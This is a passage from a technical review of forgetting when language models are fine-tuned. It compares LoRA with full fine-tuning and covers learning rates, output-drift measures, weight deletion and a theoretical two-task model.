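The recovery depends on normalisation. Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of the part of a new fact's state that is specific to it. Let γ_sh measure how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and let γ_ind measure the same for the specific part. Palit and colleagues show that the shift changes at approximately the rate

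α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the width of the hidden layer. The shift grows when σγ_sh − sγ_ind is positive and shrinks when it is negative. At first, the specific parts of the new facts point confidently to wrong answers, so γ_ind is negative. A longer shift then helps, because normalisation shrinks the rest of the state to make room for it. With σ = 1, s = 2, γ_sh = 0.1 and γ_ind = −1, the expression is 2.1 and the shift grows.

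Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γ_ind is positive. If it is 1, the expression becomes −1.9. The shift now masks correct information, so training on the new facts shrinks it, towards a stable length of 0.1 in this example. The old states also move back, and the model gives some of the old answers again even though it has not been trained on them since pretraining. The recovery is incomplete, partly because training acts less strongly on the shift as the model stops making errors on the new facts.

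The slow decline comes from the specific parts of the keys. These overlap slightly and at random, by about 1/√d, so each new fact also pushes each old state a little in its own direction. These pushes accumulate, and no term in the equations reverses them. When the memory gave a wrong answer to a question from A, the answer matched the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as it matched a random new fact, which is the pattern that interference from key overlap should produce.

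Changing any of the three ingredients changes what happens to A:

| Change to the model or data | Recall of A |
|---|---|
| None | Collapses, partly recovers, then declines slowly |
| Less shared structure in the keys | Collapses more slowly; with little sharing, only declines gradually |
| New answers from the whole vocabulary | Only declines gradually |
| No normalisation, or a ReLU in its place | Collapses and never recovers |

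Palit and colleagues also removed the part of the update to W₁ that reads the shared direction μ, and kept the rest. When recall of A was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to 91%, so by then some associations had damage that this edit could not repair.

When the researchers prevented the shift by blocking updates along μ throughout fine-tuning, the collapse disappeared, but recall of A after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. A measure that keeps old facts accessible early in training may therefore do nothing to prevent their later erasure.

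### The same shift in small transformers

Palit and colleagues then trained an eight-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks on biographies of 4,000 invented people. For each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, half of the people had answers from one list and half from another. They fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second list.

Recall for the people with answers from the first list fell to 12%, though for 86% of their facts the correct answer still ranked first within its own list. The researchers averaged the change in answer scores over all these people's facts about the same attribute, and subtracted that average from the scores. Recall then declined slowly instead of collapsing. Keeping only the average change still produced a collapse and recovery, but a shallower one. Near the lowest point, then, the average change brought many facts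 close to failure, and the smaller changes specific to each fact made them fail.

In a version with feed-forward blocks, recall fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later fell to 75%. Subtracting the average change raised the lowest recall from 53% to 99%. The feed-forward matrices accounted for nearly half of the shift, as did the attention value and output matrices together. The query and key matrices accounted for about 3%.

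The timing also fits the theory. In the version without feed-forward blocks, recall of the old facts was lowest between step 34 and step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but at that point the model always recalled 36–44% of the new facts. This proportion was higher when there were fewer new facts to learn, as in the associative memory.

### Invented people and real products

A pretrained language model is a harder test, because researchers can choose the new answers but not how much structure the model's keys share. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and tracked 422 facts it had learned in pretraining. They describe no adapters and updated all the weight matrices in the transformer blocks, so their results are for full fine-tuning.

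In one set of runs, the new facts were randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for invented people. In another, they were about which company makes a real product. In both, the researchers chose new answers that shared no first token with any of the tracked old answers.

Recall of the old facts first rose from 87% to about 93%. Before fine-tuning, the model got 54 of them wrong, but for 47 of those it already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers. These facts were hidden because the model gave a higher probability to continuing the sentence with something other than an answer. Training on documents full of facts then made answers in general more likely.

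Recall then fell in both sets of runs. With invented people, it partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, then declined again. With real products, it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. According to the researchers, an invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so the shared direction soon stops being useful and training undoes the shift. A product's type does give a clue to its maker (a car probably comes from a carmaker), so the shift remains useful.

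The comparison does not isolate this cause, as Palit and colleagues acknowledge, because the two kinds of facts differ in other ways. For example, the product facts had 407 possible answers, all manufacturers, while the facts about people had 66 possible answers across four attributes.

### Removing the top direction of the update

In the associative memory, the common shift comes from a rank-one part of the update, which dominates early in fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues therefore removed the largest singular component from the update to each of OLMo's 112 weight matrices. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-one matrix of the same size. Shuttleworth and colleagues had rescaled intruder dimensions, which are singular vectors of the whole fine-tuned matrix rather than of the update.

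| New facts, training step | Old facts: as trained | Old facts: top direction removed | Old facts: random matrix subtracted | New facts: as trained | New facts: top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people, 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products, 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products, 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

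At step 400, the edit restored about two thirds of the recall lost after training on facts about invented people and about three quarters of the recall lost after training on facts about real products. The training on real products had therefore hidden many old facts that further training never revealed.

Removing the top direction also makes the update smaller, and shrinking almost any update reduces forgetting. The random control does not account for this, because subtracting an unrelated matrix does not shrink the update. But shrinkage alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the top direction held only about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. Scaling down the whole update by 8% would remove the same amount. Under the quadratic approximation used earlier for intruders, that would undo only about 15% of the forgetting.

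Stopping training earlier could also have provided part of the benefit. With real products, the edited model at step 400 recalled 66% of the new facts and 79% of the old ones. When the model first reached 66% on the new facts during ordinary training, it recalled 72% of the old ones. Using that earlier checkpoint would therefore have recovered about 17 of the 24 percentage points, but no checkpoint with the same recall of new facts would have recovered the other seven.

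Palit and colleagues call their associative memory "deliberately extreme" and expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data, though the collapse itself may be more general. They also tested only one pretrained language model.

### The opposite edit

The repair that Abro and Tahir describe in *Spectral Unforgetting* does the reverse and removes the small components of each update, which for a square matrix are those with singular values below about 2.86 times the median. They tested it on two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, each fully fine-tuned separately on seven tasks.

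On benchmarks where fine-tuning had lowered the score by at least three points, the edit recovered 81% of the drop on average, while the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the fine-tuning task. In the most extreme case, training on medical questions had reduced a Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. The edit recovered about 88% of that drop without using any mathematics data, so most of the ability must have been hidden.

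Part of this recovery probably comes from shrinking the update. Moving all the weights part of the way back to their pretrained values recovered 76% of the losses on average, and 92% in the mathematics case. Abro and Tahir's method was better mainly because it preserved more of fine-tuning's improvements on other benchmarks.

The two edits may address different kinds of damage. When learning many new facts pushes the model in the same direction, the damaging change can dominate the update. In a model trained on a task such as answering medical questions, the largest directions may carry mostly useful learning, so the size of a direction alone does not determine whether removing it will reveal old knowledge.

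Abro and Tahir's method would also leave an ordinary LoRA update unchanged. A rank-16 update to a matrix with thousands of rows and columns has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the median singular value is zero and every nonzero component exceeds the threshold.

### What should carry over to LoRA

In the associative memory, a rank-one adapter can produce the common shift exactly, with an update that reads along μ and writes along −δ̄. A low rank should therefore not prevent the collapse, provided the adapter modifies matrices that can write the shift. Adapters on the query and key matrices alone would probably produce a weaker shift, judging by where it appeared in the small transformers.

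While LoRA's A matrix is still random, the shift will be less uniform. Every old state still moves along δ̄, but the distance varies between facts, especially at low rank. At rank 1 with α = 0.5, the variation is about as large as the average distance, so some old states move in the opposite direction. As training continues, A should turn towards μ, and the shift should become more uniform.

Recovery may be harder at low rank. The shift retracts only after the model has learned the new facts individually, so an adapter without enough capacity to learn them could leave the old facts hidden. This is unlikely to matter for modest datasets, since Kaplan and colleagues' rank-16 adapters learned about 95% of 8,000 unknown facts. LoRA also usually leaves the output layer frozen, which helps slightly. In the associative memory, freezing W₂ raised recovered recall of A from 56% to 61%, because W₂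 would otherwise have kept some of the bias towards the new answers.

The top-direction edit makes sense only above rank 1. At rank 1, the top direction is the whole update to each matrix, so removing it everywhere restores the pretrained model.

### Evidence from models trained with LoRA

The closest test of recovery after LoRA concerns abilities rather than individual facts. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on sequences of five tasks, using rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. They represented each task by a function vector. To compute it, they gave the model worked examples of the task, averaged the output of each of ten influential attention heads, and added the averages.

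Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow old ones without overwriting them. Subtracting the newest task's function vector from one fine-tuned model's activations raised its HellaSwag score from 39.5% to 49.1%. In another experiment, adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag raised scores by 7.3 points on average.

The subtraction is better evidence than the addition, because adding a task's function vector can also help a model that has forgotten nothing, by making clear which task to perform. The gains from addition are also imprecise. Each benchmark had only 190 questions, so the rise from 39.5% to 49.1% amounts to about 18 more correct answers. The researchers also reported the best addition result from five layers, which will have inflated the average somewhat.

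They also saw scores rebound during training on new data alone. While a Llama 2 model learned five summarisation tasks in turn, its score on counting objects fell to 67% of the original after the second task and rose to 122% after the fourth. A score above the original suggests that the later tasks did more than uncover an old ability. For example, the model may have learned to answer in a more suitable form.

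In *SEFE*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between two kinds of forgetting in models that handle both images and text. They call forgetting "superficial" if the model answers in the wrong form, such as giving the coordinates of a box in reply to a multiple-choice question. They call it "essential" if the form is right but the content is wrong, and treat this as a true loss of knowledge. Rewriting a tenth of each training dataset into other question formats greatly reduced superficial forgetting, and they designed a modified version of LoRA to reduce the essential kind. But a wrong answer in the right form does not prove that the knowledge is gone. When Palit and colleagues' small transformer gave answers from the other list instead of the correct ones, that would count as essential forgetting, yet subtracting one common change restored nearly all the correct answers.

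For individual facts, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) observed what looks like a common shift at rank 1 in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They trained adapters on the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked each adapted model about 21,000 questions with ten different prompts. After training on ten facts the model did not know, the number of distinct answers fell from about 48,000 to 23,000, and the model answered with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times.

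Of the 2,732 facts that the original model had always answered correctly, this adapted model never got 409 right. In 29% of those cases, it gave one of the answers it was now overusing. That leaves most of the losses to other causes, such as interference between particular facts. In the model trained on 100 unknown facts, overused answers accounted for only 5% of such losses. Pletenev and colleagues did not test whether the lost facts could be recovered. Their adapters had rank 1, so separating a common shift from fact-specific changes would require repeating the experiment at a higher rank.

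## Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

Whether LoRA deserves its reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning depends on how the two methods are compared. After the same amount of training, LoRA usually forgets less. When the two perform equally well on the new task, the answer depends largely on how the researchers chose the learning rates. Studies that train on a sequence of tasks disagree.

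### After the same amount of training

LoRA's reputation for forgetting less owes much to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used question-and-answer datasets (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for mathematics), repeated for up to 16 epochs. The LoRA adapters covered all the weight matrices at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with α = 2r. They searched for the best learning rate separately for LoRA and for full fine-tuning.

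They measured learning with programming or school mathematics problems, and retention as the average score on three tests of common sense and science reasoning. The scores below don't always come from the same checkpoint, because the new-task scores are mostly each method's best.

| Training | LoRA rank | New task: LoRA | New task: full | Retention: LoRA | Retention: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
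| Code, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 64 | 0.417 | 0.497 | 0.509 | 0.414 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.203 | 0.293 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 256 | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

On code, full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA did at any rank. On mathematics, the rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. Higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more.

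LoRA may have forgotten less only because it learned less. After 20 billion tokens of code, the best adapter had only reached the score that full fine-tuning reached after about 4 billion. Comparing the two at 20 billion tokens therefore compares a model that has learned a lot with one that has learned much less, and would usually forget less for that reason alone.

### When LoRA learns as much

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman tested when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning, using ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example and reached the same final loss. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at low ranks. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. In some cases it also fell behind when the batches were large, and raising the rank did not fix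 this.

These results required a suitable learning rate and adapters on all the weight matrices, especially those in the feed-forward layers. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both will usually put one of them at a disadvantage.

A rough calculation shows why Biderman and colleagues' adapters matched full fine-tuning in some runs but not in others. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A rank-256 adapter on all of Llama-2-7B's matrices has about 640 million parameters, so it could hold 1.3 to 2.6 billion bits. Code instruction tuning used 73 million tokens, which leaves at least 17 bits per token. That is ample, and the adapter did match full fine-tuning there (0.498 against 0.497). Continued pretraining used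 20 billion tokens, which leaves about 0.1 bits per token, and the adapter fell short of full fine-tuning.

However, learning less does not guarantee forgetting less. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. The researchers used the same small learning rate, 0.00001, for every method. That rate was probably too low for LoRA, which could explain why it learned less but is unlikely to explain why it forgot more.

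*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports another exception in Gemma 3 1B. The smallest adapters scored slightly below full training, both on questions about events before the model's original cutoff date and on questions about later events. Higher-rank adapters matched or slightly exceeded full training on both sets of questions, so a higher rank improved both learning and retention.

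### At equal performance on the new task

Biderman and colleagues plotted retention against learning for each length of training. The results differed between code and mathematics. In code instruction tuning, the rank-256 LoRA adapter matched full fine-tuning's score and forgot less. In continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning also forgot more at any score that both methods reached. In mathematics instruction tuning, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. In continued pretraining on mathematics, the two curves roughly overlapped, but full fine-tuning went on to reach much higher scores without forgetting more.

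Shuttleworth and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with RoBERTa, which reached equivalent accuracy under both methods on six classification tasks. On every task, full fine-tuning worsened its predictions on pretraining text more than LoRA did. They concluded that LoRA forgets less even when it fits the new task equally well, though LoRA forgot more at high learning rates in their sweep. Two models with equal accuracy may also have changed by very different amounts, because a classifier can keep becoming more confident in answers it already gets right.

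*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports about as much forgetting with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. It compares full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B with rank-16 adapters on the model's attention matrices, and counts the questions each model learned and forgot on four benchmarks. Across all four, LoRA learned 551 questions and forgot 705, while full fine-tuning learned 549 and forgot 703. Both methods used plain stochastic gradient descent, which is unusual for language models.

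Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) most directly challenge the claim that LoRA forgets less, in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on mathematics, general instructions and code, trying a range of learning rates for each method. They included checkpoints from partway through training and kept those with the best combinations of learning and retention. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher-rank adapters generally had a better trade-off than lower-rank ones. Full fine-tuning also had a better trade-off than LoRA when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics.

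This result is compatible with Biderman and colleagues' findings. Biderman and colleagues gave each method the learning rate at which it learned best. When Liu and colleagues did the same, they also found that LoRA learned less and forgot less. But a lower learning rate makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less too, and the resulting models were better than LoRA's. (Their 7-billion-parameter test used the mathematics instructions, on which Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning preferable. Nobody seems to have repeated it at that size on code, where LoRA had looked better.)

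LoRA may still forget less in practice when people tune the learning rate only for the new task. If they also measure retention and tune for it, full fine-tuning may be the better choice.

The advantage of full fine-tuning also depended on using the same optimizer as in pretraining. GPT-2 models pretrained with either AdamW, a common version of Adam, or Muon forgot less when fine-tuned with the same optimizer. Models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent forgot far more at the same level of learning, so the similar losses in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* may not carry over to ordinary training. Liu and colleagues argue that an optimizer shapes the activations during pretraining, and that updates from the same optimizer do less damage to what those activations support. LoRA trains A and B with AdamW, but the resulting change to the whole matrix differs from the one AdamW would make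 directly.

### Over a sequence of tasks

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. With LoRA, they merged the adapter into the weights after each task and started a new one. They then tested the models on all the tasks, first retraining the small output layer for each one. LoRA and full fine-tuning began with equal accuracy on the first task. As training continued, the LoRA models lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned models at every rank, and the lowest ranks lost it fastest.

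"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" attributes LoRA's forgetting over a sequence of tasks to the intruder dimensions that build up in the merged weights. A model trained on one task might have too few of them to cancel LoRA's advantage in forgetting less, while a model trained on six has many. Training on tasks in sequence doesn't isolate intruder dimensions as the cause, though, because merging also adds up all the other parts of the updates.

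*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for BERT, a similar model, over four tasks. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on the earlier tasks, and LoRA lost 0.6. But full fine-tuning had higher final accuracy over all the tasks, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

These figures imply that LoRA learned the tasks poorly in the first place. If forgetting is the drop from a task's accuracy just after training, and there was no forgetting on the last task, then average accuracy just after training was about 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA. The study therefore supports the claim that LoRA preserves what it has learned, but not the claim that it does so while performing as well as full fine-tuning.

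Users can avoid this problem by keeping a separate adapter for each task and never merging them, as Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend. This doesn't work if one model has to combine everything it has learned.

### What low rank protects in theory

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, give a theory of when limiting the rank should preserve an old ability. The model is a single matrix W. Each task's inputs contain a strong signal along that task's directions and weak noise along all the others, and the right answer depends only on the signal. The two tasks' signal directions are perpendicular. Pretraining has found the right matrix for the old task, Θ_old, and fine-tuning uses only data from the new task.

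In the new task's data, the directions that matter for the old task contain only noise. The best matrix for the new task maps these directions to zero, so full fine-tuning removes Θ_old completely if it runs until the new task's loss stops falling. The loss on the old task then rises to at least C, the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

LoRA can correct only r directions, and it corrects the largest errors first. Those come from the new task's signal. If the new task needs r_new directions, only the remaining r − r_new can remove parts of Θ_old. The loss on the old task is then at most about

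C × (r − r_new)/D_old

where D_old is the stable rank of Θ_old, which roughly counts the directions that the old ability uses. If r_new is 1 and D_old is 100, a rank-9 adapter loses at most about 8% of C. If D_old is 10, it could lose 80%.

The adapter's rank, r, also limits how well it can learn the new task. The new task's remaining loss is at least C × (1 − r/D_new), where D_new is the stable rank of the matrix that the task requires. If D_new is 100, a rank-8 adapter leaves at least 92% of the loss. Low rank should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is spread over many directions.

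In this model, however, stopping full fine-tuning early would also protect the old task. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, gradient descent corrects the signal directions 100 times as fast as the noise directions. By the time full fine-tuning has removed 99% of the new task's loss, it has shrunk Θ_old by only about 2%, which raises the old task's loss by about 0.05% of C. Low rank has an advantage only if training continues long after the model has learned the new task.

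Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the idea by training three reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. Rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved most of the reasoning ability that full fine-tuning damaged. Rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best trade-off between safety and reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting 16 middle layers did about as well as adapting all 48, with small losses on programming tests.

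LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off when a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model was taught to refuse. The suggested explanation is that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does, as the theory would require. But this explanation is based on how complex the two abilities seem, and the chat model was also much smaller than the others.

### Learning rate

Learning rate affects forgetting even in full fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of 1 billion parameters on conversations at several learning rates. Among checkpoints that had reached the same training loss, those trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original model.

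To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured how the representations and the loss change along individual training steps. The representations rotate roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but the loss falls by less and less as the step gets longer. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 1 and a step twice as long lowers it by 1.6. Lowering the loss by 8 then takes eight short steps or five long ones. The five long steps are as long as ten short ones, so if the rotations add up, they rotate the representations 25% further for the same reduction in loss.

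*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found that smaller learning rates give a better balance between performance on the new task and general ability.

A low learning rate has a cost. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small English models to the same loss on Spanish text, lower rates reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns. At low rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps and brought no further benefit. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that simply lowering the rate reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task uncompetitive. It proposes a variable rate instead, based on a proof that the forgetting from one step is at most proportional to

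learning rate × √(loss on the current batch)

With a constant learning rate, this limit is highest early in fine-tuning, when the loss is high. Reducing the rate early should therefore protect more old knowledge than making the same reduction later.

These results make it harder to attribute forgetting to rank. With α = 2r, LoRA's best learning rate depends strongly on the rank. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), it fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512 for mathematics instructions. An experiment that keeps α = 2r and uses the same learning rate for every rank will therefore tend to train high ranks too fast or low ranks too slowly. According to Schulman, the best learning rate is roughly the same at every rank under the original scaling with α fixed, because γ falls as the rank rises.

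An unusually high learning rate can also change how methods rank on forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters. LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, the learning rate selected for LoRA was unusually high, and LoRA forgot the most.

The learning rates of LoRA and full fine-tuning are not directly comparable, because LoRA's rate applies to A and B, while full fine-tuning's applies to the whole matrix. LoRA's higher best rate therefore does not mean that it changes the model faster. A fair comparison requires trying several rates for each method and recording both learning and forgetting, as Liu and colleagues did.

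### Spare capacity

How much a model forgets also depends on how much capacity it has left for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of 6 million parameters on different amounts of text and then trained them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left, so any improvement in Spanish made its English worse. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

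Rofin and colleagues propose another reason why long pretraining can make a model more fragile. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which tends to leave the weights at a point where changing them raises the loss more steeply. A fine-tuning step of the same size then does more damage. Both causes could operate together, and neither involves the rank of the update.

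A low rank limits how much new information fine-tuning can store, but it does not give the model more room for old knowledge. When the new information fits in the adapter, LoRA can learn as much of it as full fine-tuning and cause nearly as much forgetting, as Kaplan and colleagues found with thousands of facts the model did not know.

### How far the outputs move

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. They tried the size of the weight change, the number of weights changed and the rank of the gradients. None of these tracked forgetting consistently. The best predictor was how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task. For one input, they measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

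KL = sum over answers y of p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y)/p(y))

Here p₀ gives the original model's probabilities and p the fine-tuned model's. They averaged the result over inputs from the new task.

Two fine-tuned models can perform equally well on a task and still have very different KL divergences from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a probability of 0.45 to each of two acceptable answers to a question, and 0.1 to a wrong answer. After fine-tuning, two models each answer correctly 99% of the time. The first gives each acceptable answer a probability of 0.495, for a divergence of 0.14. The second gives one of them 0.98 and the other 0.01, for a divergence of 1.59.

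Shenfeld and colleagues tested the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting in a small image classifier with several acceptable labels for each image. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and changed the outputs less. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of answers the model already tends to give. In the small classifier, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they chose the labels that required the smallest change in the outputs.

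The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting may be weaker in other settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks, across several models, methods and datasets. A linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in that drop, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

Marek and colleagues provide more direct evidence that changes in the outputs matter, although they measured those changes on familiar kinds of text rather than on the new task. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generate text from an empty prompt, which resembled pretraining data. They then taught the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with a penalty on the KL divergence over the generated text. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. This result fits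 with the success of Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, which used a similar penalty.

### Deleting a few weights

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, compared output drift and forgetting under LoRA, full fine-tuning and their own method, Deletion Tuning. Deletion Tuning sets selected weights to zero and leaves the rest at their pretrained values. It applies only to each feed-forward block's gate matrix, which controls how much of each hidden unit's signal passes through. Training adjusts a score for each weight in that matrix, and at the end the weights with negative scores become zero.

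One study used reinforcement learning to train Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on school mathematics. Deletion Tuning zeroed less than 0.05% of the weights. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning and 83.4% for rank-one LoRA. With the 1-billion-parameter model, it learned less, scoring 54.4% compared with 60.5% for full fine-tuning.

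Lu and colleagues measured forgetting on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. They also tested sparse fine-tuning, which trains a small random selection of the weights.

| Method | KL divergence on the new task | Change in average score on old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0 (1B model), 1.5 (8B model) | Down 1.3 to 3.1 points |
| LoRA and sparse fine-tuning | 0.4 to 1.3 | Down by up to 5.4 points |
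| Deletion Tuning | At most 0.05 | Within 1 point |

Deletion Tuning changed the model's outputs least and caused the least forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues' results would suggest. But the largest drop, 5.4 points, came from LoRA or sparse fine-tuning at a KL divergence of at most 1.3. Full fine-tuning reached a divergence of 1.5 and never caused a drop of more than 3.1 points. KL divergence therefore distinguishes Deletion Tuning from the other methods better than it ranks those methods by forgetting.

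The number of changed weights does not explain the difference. One version of sparse fine-tuning trained 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning removed, but forgot more. Low rank doesn't explain it either. Forgetting did not simply rise or fall with the stable rank of the updates, which was 1 to 2 for LoRA, 66 to 93 for Deletion Tuning, and 410 to 650 for sparse fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues conclude that deletion itself keeps forgetting low, because it can only remove a weight's contribution, not give the weight a new value. Their comparison leaves other explanations open. Deletion Tuning changed only the gates, whereas LoRA adapted seven matrices in each block and sparse fine-tuning could change any of the model's parameters. LoRA's learning rate was also 100 times that of full fine-tuning (0.0001 versus 0.000001), while Schulman found a ratio of about 10 to be best. LoRA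 might have forgotten less at a lower learning rate, or with adapters on the gates alone.

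## Why the direction of the update matters as well as its rank

Rank limits how many directions an update can read from and write to in a weight matrix. Whether the old tasks use those same directions depends on the update's orientation.

### Two updates of equal size

Suppose W0 is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, so its output equals its input, and the model's answer is whichever of the two outputs is larger. In the old task, the input is (1, 0) and the first answer is right. In the new task, the input is (1, 1) and fine-tuning has to make the second output larger. The table shows three rank-one updates that do this, all with strength 2 and all writing along b = (0, 1).

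| Reads a | Output for the new input | Output for the old input | Old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | Right |
| (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | Wrong |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 3.8) | (1, 1.4) | Wrong |

The updates with read directions (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same effect on the new input, but only one loses the old answer. A gradient step on the new example alone would have the new input as its read direction, as in the bottom row, and here it would also lose the old answer.

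An update can also be harmless because of which outputs it changes. If the old task used only the first output, none of these three updates would affect it.

When the orientation is random, rank hardly matters. Let ΔW be an update with n input dimensions and randomly chosen read directions. For an old input k, the average squared change in the output is

(sum of squared singular values of ΔW) × |k|² / n

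Rank does not appear in this formula, which fits Koubbi and colleagues' finding that random matrices of the same total size did the same damage at every rank. But trained updates are not random, so we also need to know how training orients them.

### A solvable model of two tasks

In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) describe exactly how a small network changes as it learns one task and then a second.

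In each task, the correct answers come from a "teacher", a fixed network with five hidden units. Each unit takes the dot product of the input with its own feature vector and passes the result through an S-shaped function. The teacher then adds up the five results, with the signs reversed in the second task. The inputs are random vectors drawn from the same distribution in both tasks. A number c sets how similar the tasks are. The second teacher's features are perpendicular to the first teacher's at c = 0 and identical to them at c = 1.

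The "student" has ten hidden units, twice as many as either teacher. Both tasks share its first layer, but each has its own output weights, called a head. In the first task, the student trains the first layer W0 and the first head. Both are then frozen. In the second task, it trains a new head and an adapter on the first layer, which becomes

W0 + (γ/√r)BA

Because the old head is frozen, any forgetting must come from the adapter's change to the shared layer.

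The inputs are Gaussian, so the errors on both tasks depend only on the head weights and on overlaps between weight vectors (their dot products divided by the number of input dimensions). For the old task, an important overlap is the one between hidden unit k and old feature m:

overlap = R_km + (γ/√r) × sum over i of B_ki Λ_mi

R_km is the overlap at the start of the second task and stays fixed. B_ki is how strongly the adapter's i-th direction writes to unit k, and Λ_mi is the overlap between that direction's read vector and the old feature. A similar formula gives the overlap with each new feature. The adapter also changes the overlaps among the hidden units. As the number of input dimensions grows, the randomness of training averages out, and a closed set of differential equations determines all these quantities throughout training, and therefore both errors. Simulations with 1,000 input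 dimensions matched the equations closely.

Old inputs in this model point in every direction, so whichever input direction an update reads, it will affect some of them. Unless its effects cancel exactly, the update leaves the old task intact only if the old head doesn't use the hidden units that the update changes.

### When LoRA interferes less

Early in training, the student's hidden units all respond to nearly the same mixture of the teacher's features. Later, each unit specialises to match one feature.

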